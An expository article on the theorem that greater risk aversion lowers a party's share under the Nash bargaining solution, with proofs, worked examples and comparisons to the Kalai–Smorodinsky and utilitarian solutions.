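# Risk aversion as a disadvantage in Nash bargaining

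## Nash's bargaining problem and the meaning of risk aversion (1950–1975)

Nash bargaining, introduced by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is a mathematical model of two parties who can both gain from a deal but have to agree on its terms. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is its utility from the deal minus its utility if the talks fail. Between 1977 and 1981 several economists proved that, under this solution, a party that becomes more averse to risk gets less and its opponent gets more when the possible deals involve no risk. Nash had not discussed this effect. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, count it among the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature.

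### Two parties and a dollar

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) covers situations such as a single buyer and seller, two states negotiating over trade, or an employer and a union. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently brought such situations into game theory, but they had not tried to determine what the opportunity to play is worth to each player, except in two-player zero-sum games. To find that value, Nash idealised heavily, assuming that both parties are highly rational, bargain equally well, and fully know each other's tastes, including any aversion to risk.

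Suppose two parties can split a dollar in any way they both accept, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. Let x be the first party's share and 1 − x the second's, and let u and v be the functions that give each party's utility from its own share. Each split then yields a pair of utilities, (u(x), v(1 − x)). A bargaining problem consists of the set S of all utility pairs the parties can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point d, the pair they get if they fail to agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from S in every such problem.

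Nash assumed that S is compact (bounded and including its own edge) and convex (a straight line between any two points of S stays inside S). S is convex if the parties can choose between agreements at random. For example, if one agreement gives the utilities (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the parties can toss a fair coin between them to get expected utilities of (½, ½), and other odds give the rest of the line between the two points.

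### Utility measured with gambles

The functions u and v are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices among lotteries, so not every measure that rises with a party's satisfaction will serve. Nash called the objects of choice "anticipations." In his example, Mr. Smith might know that he will get a Buick tomorrow, or that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac. If a person's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, some function u ranks all the lotteries by expected utility. A lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has the utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

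That equation also gives a way to measure u from the party's choices, without asking how much it enjoys the money. The scale runs from u = 0 for getting nothing to u = 1 for getting the whole dollar. The party chooses between 30 cents for sure and a ticket that pays the dollar with probability p, and p is adjusted until the party is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.55, then u(0.30) = 0.55. Repeating this for other amounts gives the rest of the curve.

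The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function a·u + b, with a positive, describes the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. So a claim that one party gained twice as many units as the other is meaningless, since doubling the other's scale would make the two gains equal.

Attitudes to risk show up in the shape of the curve. Take someone who prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The flip pays $50 on average, so this person gives up $10 of average winnings to avoid it. In utilities, u(40) > ½u(100) + ½u(0). A straight line from u(0) to u(100) would reach that halfway height only at $50, and this person's curve has passed it by $40. A curve that lies above its chords is concave, and a person with a concave u is risk-averse. The square root is the stock example: √40 is about 6.3, while the flip yields ½ × 10 = 5. In fact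 a sure $25 would match the flip, since √25 = 5, and economists call that $25 the flip's certainty equivalent. (Whether the bend records a dislike of risk as such or the shrinking value of each further dollar is a question on which economists and philosophers disagree.)

A comparison of two people's risk aversion must not depend on the zero and unit chosen for each utility function. By the usual definition, party A is more risk-averse than party B if A's utility function is an increasing concave transformation of B's, u_A = φ(u_B). The transformation bends B's curve further. For example, a party whose utility is the fourth root of x is more risk-averse than one whose utility is the square root of x, who is more risk-averse than one whose utility is x.

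In the lecture notes *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, Crawford (1991) proves that this definition agrees with other tests that look quite different. One test requires A's Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(x)/u′(x), to be at least as large as B's at every x. The coefficient is named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. The second derivative alone would not work as a measure, because multiplying u by ten also multiplies u″ by ten. The ratio does not change, because u′ also grows tenfold.

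Another test, based on behaviour, is whether A's certainty equivalent is no higher than B's for every lottery. With a fourth-root utility, the $100 flip is worth a sure $6.25, against $25 with the square root. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave φ over a lottery's outcomes is never more than φ of the average. So A's expected utility from a lottery, which is the average of φ(u_B), is at most φ of B's expected utility, which is the utility A would get from B's certainty equivalent. A would therefore accept B's certainty equivalent, and perhaps a smaller amount, in place of the lottery.

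The ordering is only partial, so many pairs of people cannot be ranked by risk aversion. For example, two people dividing a dollar might have the utility functions √x and 1 − e^(−x), where x is in dollars. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 1/(2x) for the first person and 1 everywhere for the second. The first person is more risk-averse below 50 cents and less risk-averse above, so neither is more risk-averse overall. Theorems about "the more risk-averse party" do not apply to such a pair.

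### Four axioms and a product

In his 1950 paper, Nash listed properties that a solution ought to have (textbooks now count four) and showed that only one rule has them all. He did not model offers and counter-offers.

The first is efficiency, which means the parties do not settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. The second is symmetry. If swapping the parties' utilities leaves S and d unchanged, both parties get the same utility, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. The third, scale invariance, requires that changing the zero or unit of a party's utility leave the chosen agreement unchanged. Nash did not list it as a condition but built it into the set-up by treating the utility scales as arbitrary. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the set of possible agreements shrinks but still contains the one the parties would have chosen,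 they still choose it.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the pair (s₁, s₂) in S that maximises

(s₁ − d₁)(s₂ − d₂),

among the pairs that leave neither party below its disagreement utility. For the dollar, with the utility of nothing set at zero, this means choosing x to maximise u(x)·v(1 − x). If both utilities are linear in money, the product is x(1 − x) and the parties get 50 cents each. Nash reached the same conclusion for bargainers who can pay each other in money and whose utility is roughly linear over the sums at stake: they make equal profits. With more than two parties the product runs over all of their gains, and that is how Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, states it.

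The proof shows why the solution maximizes a product. Scale invariance lets us choose utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Then no point of S can have coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from (1, 1) to that point would lie in S, and the product would rise above 1 along this line near (1, 1). So S fits inside a larger symmetric region whose outer edge is the line s₁ + s₂ = 2. In that region, only (1, 1) satisfies both efficiency and symmetry. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then makes (1, 1) the solution of S too, and reversing the rescaling gives the solution to the original problem.

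In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and have no money. The trade that gives the largest product of their utility gains is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill's larger number doesn't show that he got the better deal, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would raise his gain to 10, but it would also double every possible product, so the same trade would still have the largest one.

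The argument for scale invariance is that the outcome should depend on the parties' preferences, not on the numbers used to represent them (Osborne 2018, *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1, Lecture 9*). But the formal condition also applies when the payoffs themselves change. Volij and Winter imagine two parties dividing 50 poker chips, each chip worth one cent to either party, with both parties' preferences linear in money. Suppose the second party's chips now pay two cents each. This is a real increase in what that party can earn, not a relabelling, but it doubles the party's utilities, so the axiom requires the same division of the chips. Under the Nash solution each party gets 25 chips, and the second party earns twice as much as the first.

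### Equal fractions of the best case

Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, calls the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives controversial, and a small example shows why someone might object to it. Suppose both parties have utilities linear in money, and a rule caps the second party's share of the dollar at 50 cents. The Nash solution is an even split with or without the cap, since the cap rules out only agreements the parties would not have chosen anyway. But the second party has lost every prospect of getting more than half, while the first party has lost nothing, and perhaps that should affect the solution.

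It does count in the rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed. Let e₁ and e₂ be the highest utilities that each party could get from any agreement the other would not reject outright in favour of disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

(s₁ − d₁)/(e₁ − d₁) = (s₂ − d₂)/(e₂ − d₂),

so that each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the capped example those largest gains are a dollar and 50 cents. The solution gives the first party about 67 cents and the second about 33, two-thirds of the best case for each.

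The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaces Nash's fourth axiom with monotonicity: if the feasible set S grows while each party's best case stays the same, neither party ends up worse off. The Nash solution can violate monotonicity. For example, if the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outer edge of S runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (¾, ¾) to (1, 0), the Nash solution is (¾, ¾). If S then expands so that its edge runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) before dropping to (1, 0), all the old possibilities remain and each party's best case is still 1. But the product of the payoffs is now largest at (1, 0.7), so the second party loses 0.05. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead raises both parties' payoffs from 0.75 to about 0.77.

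Both solutions are scale-invariant. Changing the unit of a party's utility multiplies the Nash product of every candidate split by the same number, so the same split still maximizes it. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions, the unit cancels. The choice of zero doesn't affect either formula because both use only differences from the disagreement utility. For convenience, we can therefore give each party a utility of 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole amount, as *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) does. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split of the dollar is then the x at which u(x) = v(1 − x).

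### A division without a gamble

When two parties agree on a split of the dollar, each knows what it will get, so the agreement carries no risk. Nash also included lotteries over splits in S, but risk-averse parties have no reason to choose one. Each would rather have 50 cents for certain than toss a coin between an 80–20 split and a 20–80 split, so the coin toss is inefficient. Any other random division is inefficient for the same reason. Volij and Winter point out that the Nash solution therefore selects a certain split even if the parties are free to agree on a random one, and that one would expect the parties' attitudes to risk to make no difference.

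The parties' attitudes to risk affect the bargaining outcome. The product u(x)·v(1 − x) and the condition u(x) = v(1 − x) both depend on how u and v curve, and the curves came from choices between sure sums and lottery tickets. Scale invariance doesn't remove this dependence. It makes the zero and unit of each utility function irrelevant, so one party's utility for money can differ from another's only in its curvature, which reflects the party's willingness to gamble.

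Part of the difficulty is that Nash's formulation leaves out the dollar being divided. De Clippel (2009) observes in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* that most work on bargaining axioms is framed only in terms of utilities, in sharp contrast with most other branches of economics. A point in S does not show whether it came from a sure payment or a lottery.

One reply is that negotiation is itself risky. Osborne gives this as the reason for starting from preferences over lotteries. In 1985 the economist Alvin Roth wrote of the "strategic risk" that arises because neither party knows what the other will do, so each attaches some probability to the talks failing. Volij and Winter answer that these probabilities lie outside the model. Nash's parties know each other's tastes completely and always reach a deal, but each party's share still depends on how that party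 would choose among hypothetical gambles.

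## Why the more risk-averse party gets less under Nash (1977–1981)

When agreements are riskless, a party's greater risk aversion never hurts its opponent. This observation first appeared in Kannai's (1977) *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, which is mainly about when a concave utility function can represent a given set of preferences. Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, credits Kannai with noticing that the two-party Nash solution is risk-sensitive.

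Rausser and Simon credit the first formal statements of this result to Roth's *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979) and to *Risk Aversion and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1981), by Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler. Theorem 1 of the 1981 paper covers the Nash solution, and Theorem 2 makes the same comparison for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### The theorem and its assumptions

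Suppose the first party in a bargaining problem has utility function u. If a more risk-averse party with utility function k(u), where k is increasing and concave, replaces the first party and nothing else changes, then by Theorem 1 the second party's utility under the Nash solution does not fall. *Risk sensitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity of bargaining solutions* (de Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983) defines this property, for a change in either party, as risk sensitivity.

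The theorem requires both parties to rank gambles by expected utility, because only then does a concave transformation of u amount to greater risk aversion. It also requires agreements to be riskless, because the new set of utility pairs is formed by applying k to the first party's utility in each old pair. This is correct if the pair comes from a sure outcome. But if it comes from a coin toss between outcomes with u = 0 and u = 1, the original party's utility is ½, and the more risk-averse party's is ½k(0) + ½k(1), which is generally less than k(½). Roth and Rothblum showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982) that the result can reverse when agreements are lotteries.

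The more risk-averse party still gets less if lotteries are available but the parties have no use for them, as when two risk-averse parties divide a dollar. Two risk-loving parties would rather toss a coin for the whole dollar. Volij and Winter point out that the Nash solution then selects the coin toss no matter how much each party loves risk.

The theorem also applies only if the outcome of disagreement, the second party's utility function and the list of possible agreements stay the same. If the new party is more cautious but also has a better job offer to fall back on, the theorem does not cover the case, and the better fallback could outweigh the caution.

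The theorem compares two bargains against the same opponent, but when the bargain is over dividing a pie, it also implies a comparison between the two parties. Two parties with the same utility function split the pie evenly, by symmetry. If one of them becomes more risk-averse, the other gets at least half. So when two parties can be ranked by risk aversion, the more risk-averse one never gets the larger share.

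### Two-thirds and one-third

Suppose the first party's utility equals its share of the pie, x, and the second party's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x). The Nash product is then x√(1 − x). An even split gives 0.5 × 0.707, or about 0.354. A 60–40 split raises the product to 0.379, and it peaks at about 0.385 when the first party has two-thirds of the pie. At 75–25 it falls to 0.375. The risk-averse party therefore gets a third of the pie, whereas it would have gotten half if its utility had been linear.

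For any utilities x^a and y^b, with a and b above 0 and no higher than 1, the same calculation gives shares of a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). The last column of the table gives the second party's certainty equivalent for a coin toss for the whole pie, which falls as b falls.

| First party's power a | Second party's power b | First party's share | Second party's share | Second party's certainty equivalent for a coin toss for the pie |
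|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Only the ratio of the powers affects the shares. Two very cautious parties with the same power split the pie evenly, as two risk-neutral ones do. A party with a power of ¼ gets a fifth of the pie against a risk-neutral opponent but a third against an opponent with a power of ½.

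In these examples the parties have nothing except their shares. If utility depends on total wealth, having other money reduces the disadvantage. Suppose the second party's utility is the square root of its total wealth, and it already has a dollar when it bargains over another. Its gain from a share y is √(1 + y) − 1, which is much closer to a straight line than √y. It gets about 48 cents against a risk-neutral opponent, instead of 33.

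### The proof for a divided pie

The share x that maximises u(x)·v(1 − x) also maximises the logarithm of that product, log u(x) + log v(1 − x). Setting the derivative equal to zero gives

u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

When a small amount of pie moves from the second party to the first, the left side is the percentage rise in the first party's utility per unit of pie, and the right side is the percentage fall in the second party's. As long as the rise is larger than the fall, moving more pie to the first party increases the product of their utilities. The product is highest where the two are equal.

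As x grows, u′(x) falls or stays level and u(x) rises, so the left side of the equation falls. The second party's share shrinks, so the right side rises. The two sides are therefore equal at only one point, which lies between 0 and 1 because the product is zero if either party gets nothing.

In the running example, the condition is 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), so x = 2(1 − x) and x = 2/3. With powers a and b, the condition becomes a/x = b/(1 − x), which gives the formula for the shares in the table.

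Now replace u by k(u). Scale invariance allows k(0) = 0, so that the utility of disagreement is still zero. By the chain rule, the left side becomes

k′(u)·u′/k(u),

which is the old left side multiplied by u·k′(u)/k(u). This factor is never more than 1. The height of the curve k at u is what it has climbed since zero, and because k is concave, its slope along the way was never less than its final slope k′(u). A climb of length u at a slope of at least k′(u) reaches a height of at least u·k′(u). So k(u) ≥ u·k′(u).

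At the old split, the left side has dropped and the right side has not changed, so the second party's percentage loss from the last sliver of pie now exceeds the first party's percentage gain. The left side falls as x grows and the right side rises, so the two sides are equal again only at a smaller x, which gives the first party less and the second party more. The split stays the same only if k is a straight line from zero to the first party's old utility, because the factor is then exactly 1.

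### Boldness

A party's boldness is the ratio u′(x)/u(x), with the utility of disagreement set at zero. Burgos, Grant and Kajii call it marginal boldness and describe it as a party's willingness to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement in its position.

Suppose a party can have x for certain, or can hold out for a slightly larger share x + ε with a probability p of ending up with nothing. It should hold out if (1 − p)·u(x + ε) is more than u(x). For small ε, p must be below about ε·u′(x)/u(x). Boldness, u′(x)/u(x), is therefore the highest risk of losing everything that a party would accept per unit of extra pie. Like the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, it does not depend on the unit of utility.

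In the running example, when a dollar is split evenly, the risk-neutral party would accept about a 2% risk of losing the deal to get one more cent, while the square-root party would accept only about 1%. At the Nash split, the risk-neutral party gets 67 cents and the square-root party gets 33. Both would then accept a risk of about 1.5%, because the risk-neutral party has more to lose than at the even split and the square-root party has less.

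The inverse of boldness, u(x)/u′(x), is called the fear of ruin. *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977) introduced the name in a study of taxation by majority vote among citizens with concave von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for money.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had a similar idea in 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper. In his account, each party makes a demand. A party that holds out might get what it demands, but it might also cause the talks to fail. Zeuthen looked for the highest probability of failure each party would risk rather than accept the other's offer. He supposed that the party with the lower limit would concede next.

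Suppose the first party in the running example demands 80 cents and the second demands 50. If the first party accepts the second's offer, it gets 50 cents instead of 80, so its limit is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%. If the second party accepts the first's offer, it gets 20 cents instead of 50, so its limit is 1 − √0.2/√0.5, or about 36.8%. The second party's limit is lower, so it has to make the next concession. If its utility were linear, its limit would be 60%, and the first party would have to concede.

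John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this process leads to the Nash solution. The party with the lower limit always has the proposal with the smaller Nash product. In the example, the second party's proposal has a product of 0.354 and the first party's has 0.358. When a party concedes enough to make the other party's limit the lower one, its new proposal has a larger product than the other party's, so the concessions raise the product towards the largest available.

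This gives a plausible explanation for the theorem, in which the cautious party gives way because it is more afraid of losing the deal. But Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, note that in the original model each party considers only accepting or making a counteroffer, yet expects its opponent only to accept or quit. A bargainer who expected a counteroffer would have less reason to fear a breakdown.

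### The gambles that matter

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the usual measure of risk aversion, describes a party's attitude to small gambles around x, whereas boldness describes its attitude to a gamble between slightly more than x and nothing. A party that becomes more risk-averse everywhere becomes less bold, or at least no bolder, at every share, but a party can become less bold at every share without becoming more risk-averse everywhere.

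The proof above depends on the shape of k only between zero and the first party's utility from the old split. Rausser and Simon state as a separate result that a party does worse if it becomes more averse only to gambles whose outcomes are no better than its original share. A party that would have received half the pie loses nothing by becoming more cautious about gambles between 70% and 90% of the pie.

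They also show that a party can be more risk-averse than another about almost every gamble and still get more against every opponent. In a numerical version of their example, one party's utility rises steeply in a straight line from 0 to 0.9 over the first tenth of the pie, then slowly in another straight line to 1 at the whole pie. This party badly wants a deal but hardly cares which one. Against a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution gives it a tenth of the pie, while the square-root party would get a third.

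Yet the square-root party is the more risk-averse of the two about any gamble whose outcomes all lie above a tenth of the pie or all lie below it, because the other party's utility is a straight line on each side of that point. The party with the kinked utility can be the more cautious one only about gambles with outcomes on both sides of the kink. At a third of the pie, the kinked-utility party's boldness is 0.12 and the square-root party's is 1.5.

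This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, since neither party is more risk-averse than the other about all gambles. Rausser and Simon suggest that economists may have put too much weight on a result that a small change in its assumptions can overturn, or that aversion to losing the deal may differ from aversion to gambles among deals and deserve separate study. The formula for boldness supports the second reading, because the only risk it measures is that of losing the whole deal. A bargainer's choices among ordinary investments, none of which could leave it with nothing, would then be poor evidence of how well it will do under the Nash solution.

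### A proof without the product

The proof for the pie used derivatives and the formula for the Nash product. De Koster and colleagues found a short argument that needs neither. It starts from efficiency, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the requirement that no party does worse than it would without an agreement.

Suppose the first party becomes more risk-averse and, contrary to the theorem, the second party loses. Let A be the old agreement and B the new one, both measured in the old utilities with disagreement at zero. Since the second party has less at B than at A, efficiency requires the first party to have more. The first party's new utility is a concave function k of its old one, and scale invariance lets us choose units so that k(0) = 0 and its utility at B is unchanged. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between two of its points, so for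 any agreement between A and B the first party's new utility is at least as high as its old one.

Now consider the smaller bargaining problem that contains only the old efficient agreements from A to B, the disagreement point, and everything between them. All of its utility pairs were available in the old problem, and they are also available in the new one if a party can always throw some utility away. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the smaller problem must therefore have the same solution as the old problem, which is A, and the same solution as the new one, which is B. It can't have two solutions, so the second party cannot have lost.

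Symmetry plays no part in this argument, and the theorem therefore holds for solutions that favour one party. The main examples are the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

(s₁ − d₁)^t · (s₂ − d₂)^(1 − t)

for some t between 0 and 1. A larger t favours the first party. Hans Peters and Stef Tijs had already proved in 1981 that these solutions are risk-sensitive. De Koster and colleagues show that the only other solutions with the same four properties are the two extreme ones, which give one party the most it can get without making the other worse off than in disagreement.

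The weighted Nash solution multiplies each party's boldness by its weight. A party with square-root utility gets half the pie against a risk-neutral opponent if its weight is two-thirds and its opponent's is one-third. Someone who saw only the even split could not tell this bargain from one between two risk-neutral parties with equal weights. They would have to know or assume the weights to learn about risk aversion from the terms of a deal.

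The 1981 paper by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler also proves that any efficient, risk-sensitive solution must be scale-invariant. Changing the zero or unit of one party's utility function is a straight-line transformation, which counts as concave, and so is changing it back. Risk sensitivity means that the opponent does not lose from either change. It cannot gain from either one, because reversing the change would then make it lose, so its utility stays the same. Efficiency then fixes the other party's utility as well. An efficient rule whose result depends on the units of utility, such as one that maximises the sum of the parties' gains, therefore cannot be risk-sensitive in every problem. The converse does not hold, since de Koster and colleagues construct an efficient, scale-invariant solution that is not risk-sensitive.

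### Three or more parties

When several parties divide a pie, they are again all equally bold at the Nash solution. With power utilities, each party's share is its own exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents. Three risk-neutral parties get a third each. If one of them has a square-root utility instead, the exponents are ½, 1 and 1, so its share falls to 0.2 and the other two get 0.4 each.

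More generally, when the parties are dividing a fixed pie and each cares only about its own share, every other party gains if one becomes more risk-averse. Each party's boldness falls as its share grows, so any common level of boldness corresponds to one share for each party. If one party becomes more risk-averse, its share at the old level is smaller, and the shares no longer add up to the whole pie. The common level has to fall until they do, which gives every other party a larger share. In the example, the level falls from 3 to 2.5.

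*Risk sensitivity in bargaining with more than two participants* (Nielsen, 1984) covers bargaining over riskless outcomes in general, not only the division of a pie, so some parties' interests may coincide. Suppose that two risk-neutral parties divide a pie, and a third, a lender, will receive a payment from outside the pie equal to the first party's share, x. All three have to agree. The Nash product is x(1 − x)x, which is largest when the first party gets two-thirds. If the first party becomes more risk-averse, with utility √x, the product is largest at x = 0.6. This raises the second party's share from 0.33 to 0.4 and lowers the lender's payment from 0.67 to 0.6.

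A weaker result holds in all such problems. Let s be the old agreement and t the new one, both in the old utilities with disagreement at zero, and let R be the product of the opponents' gains. Because s was the solution before the change and t is the solution after it,

s₁·R(s) ≥ t₁·R(t) and k(t₁)·R(t) ≥ k(s₁)·R(s).

Multiplying these inequalities and cancelling R gives k(t₁)/t₁ ≥ k(s₁)/s₁. For a concave k with k(0) = 0, k(u)/u never rises as u grows. So, ties aside, t₁ is no larger than s₁, and the party that has become more risk-averse does not gain. The second inequality then implies R(t) ≥ R(s). With a single opponent, R is that opponent's gain, and this is Theorem 1. With several, R is the product of their gains. Only this product is guaranteed not to fall, so one opponent can lose if another gains enough.

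## The same comparison under Kalai–Smorodinsky and other solutions

The proof for the Nash solution doesn't carry over to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its best case instead of equalising their boldness. But Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in their 1981 paper (Theorem 2) that under this solution too, when agreements are riskless, a party never makes its opponent worse off by becoming more risk-averse.

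### Where the curves cross

When each party's utility is scaled from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole pie, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party the share x at which u(x) = v(1 − x). As x grows, u(x) rises and v(1 − x) falls, so they are equal at only one x.

If the first party becomes more risk-averse, its utility changes from u to k(u), where k is increasing and concave. Scale invariance lets us set k(0) = 0 and k(1) = 1. Because k is concave, k(u) is never less than u, so the first party's new curve lies on or above its old one at every share. At the old split, the new curve is therefore at or above the opponent's curve, so the two curves cross where the first party's share is the same or smaller. Rausser and Simon prove the theorem in much the same way.

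In the running example the condition is x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.618. The square-root party gets 0.382 of the pie, which is more than the 0.333 it gets under the Nash solution but still less than half.

The rule divides the pie unequally because the fractions it equalizes are fractions of utility, not of the pie. On a scale from 0 to 1, a utility is also a probability. A share with a utility of 0.618 is as good, to the party that gets it, as a ticket that wins the whole pie with probability 0.618. If the pie is a dollar, the risk-neutral party would want 62 cents for that ticket, while the square-root party would accept 38. The solution is the division in which each party receives its price for the same ticket, with the winning probability set so that the two prices add up to exactly a dollar. If one party becomes more risk-averse, its price for every ticket falls,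 so the winning probability has to rise, and the opponent's price with it, until the prices add up to a dollar again.

The result also holds for agreements that do not divide a pie, and for bargains among several parties. Suppose the old agreement gave every party the same fraction t of its best case. When the first party becomes more risk averse, the same agreement gives it k(t), which is at least t, and still gives the others t. The new solution makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, so it gives every opponent at least t. Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), in *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, prove that when any number of parties divide a good, all the opponents benefit under monotonic solutions in general, including this one.

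The Nash solution protects the opponents less than Kalai–Smorodinsky does. In the earlier example of a lender whose payment equals the first party's share, the payment under Nash fell from 0.67 to 0.6 when the first party's utility changed from x to √x. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, it stays at 0.5.

### How large the penalty is

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the running example and gets the same shares, but draws the wrong lesson from them. According to the example's title, one axiom punishes risk aversion and another protects it. The paper's explanation is that the Nash solution cannot detect risk aversion because it is scale-invariant, and that Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up scale invariance.

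Neither claim is right. Both solutions are scale-invariant but depend on how the utility functions curve, as the Nash shares of 67 and 33 cents show. The axiom Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped was independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Garrido-Merchán's own definition of the solution implies.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution protects the risk-averse party only partly, since 38 cents is still less than the 50 that a risk-neutral party would get. The penalty is smaller than under the Nash solution, and this holds for other exponents too. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a party with utility y^(1/4) gets 28 cents rather than the 20 it would get under Nash, and one with y^(1/10) gets 16 rather than 9.

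But the Kalai–Smorodinsky penalty can also be larger than the Nash penalty. Suppose two risk-neutral parties split a dollar evenly under both solutions, and the first party then comes to value each cent beyond the fiftieth only half as much as each earlier cent. The Nash split doesn't change, because under that solution a party loses nothing by becoming more cautious only about gambles that might give it more than its old share. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the first party's share falls to 43 cents, because fifty cents used to give it half the utility of its best case and now gives it two-thirds. Its share falls even though it changed only how it values amounts above what it was receiving.

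Rausser and Simon show that under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as under Nash's, a party can be more risk-averse than another about almost every gamble and still get more against every opponent. The theorem therefore fails, like its Nash counterpart, if "every gamble" is weakened to "almost every gamble". The party from the earlier example, whose utility rises to 0.9 over the first tenth of the pie and then slowly to 1, again gets a tenth of the pie against a risk-neutral opponent. At that division both parties have a utility of 0.9, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires.

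### Risk sensitivity as an axiom

The proof by de Koster and colleagues that avoids derivatives relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates. But they report a remark by Ehud Kalai that a weaker condition is enough, which would explain why two such different rules agree about the direction of the effect. The condition is that the solution should not move in the first party's favour if the old solution is still possible, every option the parties have lost was better for the first party than that solution, and every option they have gained is better for the second.

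Greater risk aversion changes the set of utility pairs in this way. We can scale the first party's new utility so that disagreement and the old agreement keep their old values. Because the curve k is concave, the first party's utility then rises or stays the same for agreements it ranks between those two points, and falls or stays the same for agreements it prefers to the old one. The set therefore grows on the side that favours the opponent and shrinks on the other side. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions meet Kalai's condition.

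Efficiency and risk sensitivity together imply scale invariance, but Peters and Tijs showed in 1981 that the converse fails. They conjectured that a scale-invariant solution would be risk-sensitive if it was also continuous, meaning that small changes in the bargaining problem never make the outcome jump.

De Koster and colleagues disproved this with a continuous, efficient and scale-invariant rule. The rule is the same as Kalai–Smorodinsky when both parties can reach the same, large enough fraction of their best cases. Otherwise it favours the first party, most strongly when that equal fraction is one-half, the lowest it can be. The fraction is one-half when two risk-neutral parties divide a pie. If the second party becomes more risk-averse, the fraction rises and the first party loses some or all of its advantage, so a party's greater risk aversion can hurt its opponent.

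Nobody would propose this rule for actual use. Peters finds it surprising that bargaining solutions "almost generically" confirm the intuition that a party's greater risk aversion benefits its opponents. Lahiri (1988) designed a solution to respond monotonically to changes in the disagreement point, and found in *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem* that greater risk aversion also hurts a party and helps all its opponents under that solution.

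### Adding the scaled utilities

The relative utilitarian solution, which Pivato (2007) defends in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, breaks the pattern. It scales each party's utility from 0 to 1 and picks the agreement with the largest sum of these utilities.

In the running example, the sum of utilities is x + √(1 − x). It is largest when another cent would add the same utility for either party. If y = 1 − x is the cautious party's share, this means 1 = 1/(2√y), so y = 0.25. The cautious party does worse than under either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky because its utility rises fast over the first few cents and slowly after that, so the later cents go to the other party, which gains more from them.

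Even a slightly risk-averse party can get well under half the dollar. With two risk-neutral parties, every split gives the same sum of utilities, so the utilitarian solution selects all of them, even those that give one party everything. If one party's utility is instead y^0.99, the solution selects only the split that gives that party about 37 cents. Its certainty equivalent for a coin toss for the dollar is 49.65 cents, compared with 50 cents for a risk-neutral party, so the two would be hard to tell apart in most situations.

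These examples suggest that caution is always a disadvantage here too, but it isn't. At the old solution, u′(x) = v′(1 − x). After the first party's utility changes to k(u), an extra sliver of pie raises its utility at the rate k′(u)·u′(x) and lowers the opponent's at the rate v′(1 − x). The difference is

(k′(u) − 1)·u′(x).

The first party gets more if k′(u) is above 1 at the old solution and less if it is below 1, though a kink in a utility curve can leave the split unchanged. Because k rises from 0 to 1 as u does, its average slope is 1, and because k is concave, it is steepest at low values of u. Greater risk aversion therefore tends to help a party whose utility was low and hurt one whose utility was high.

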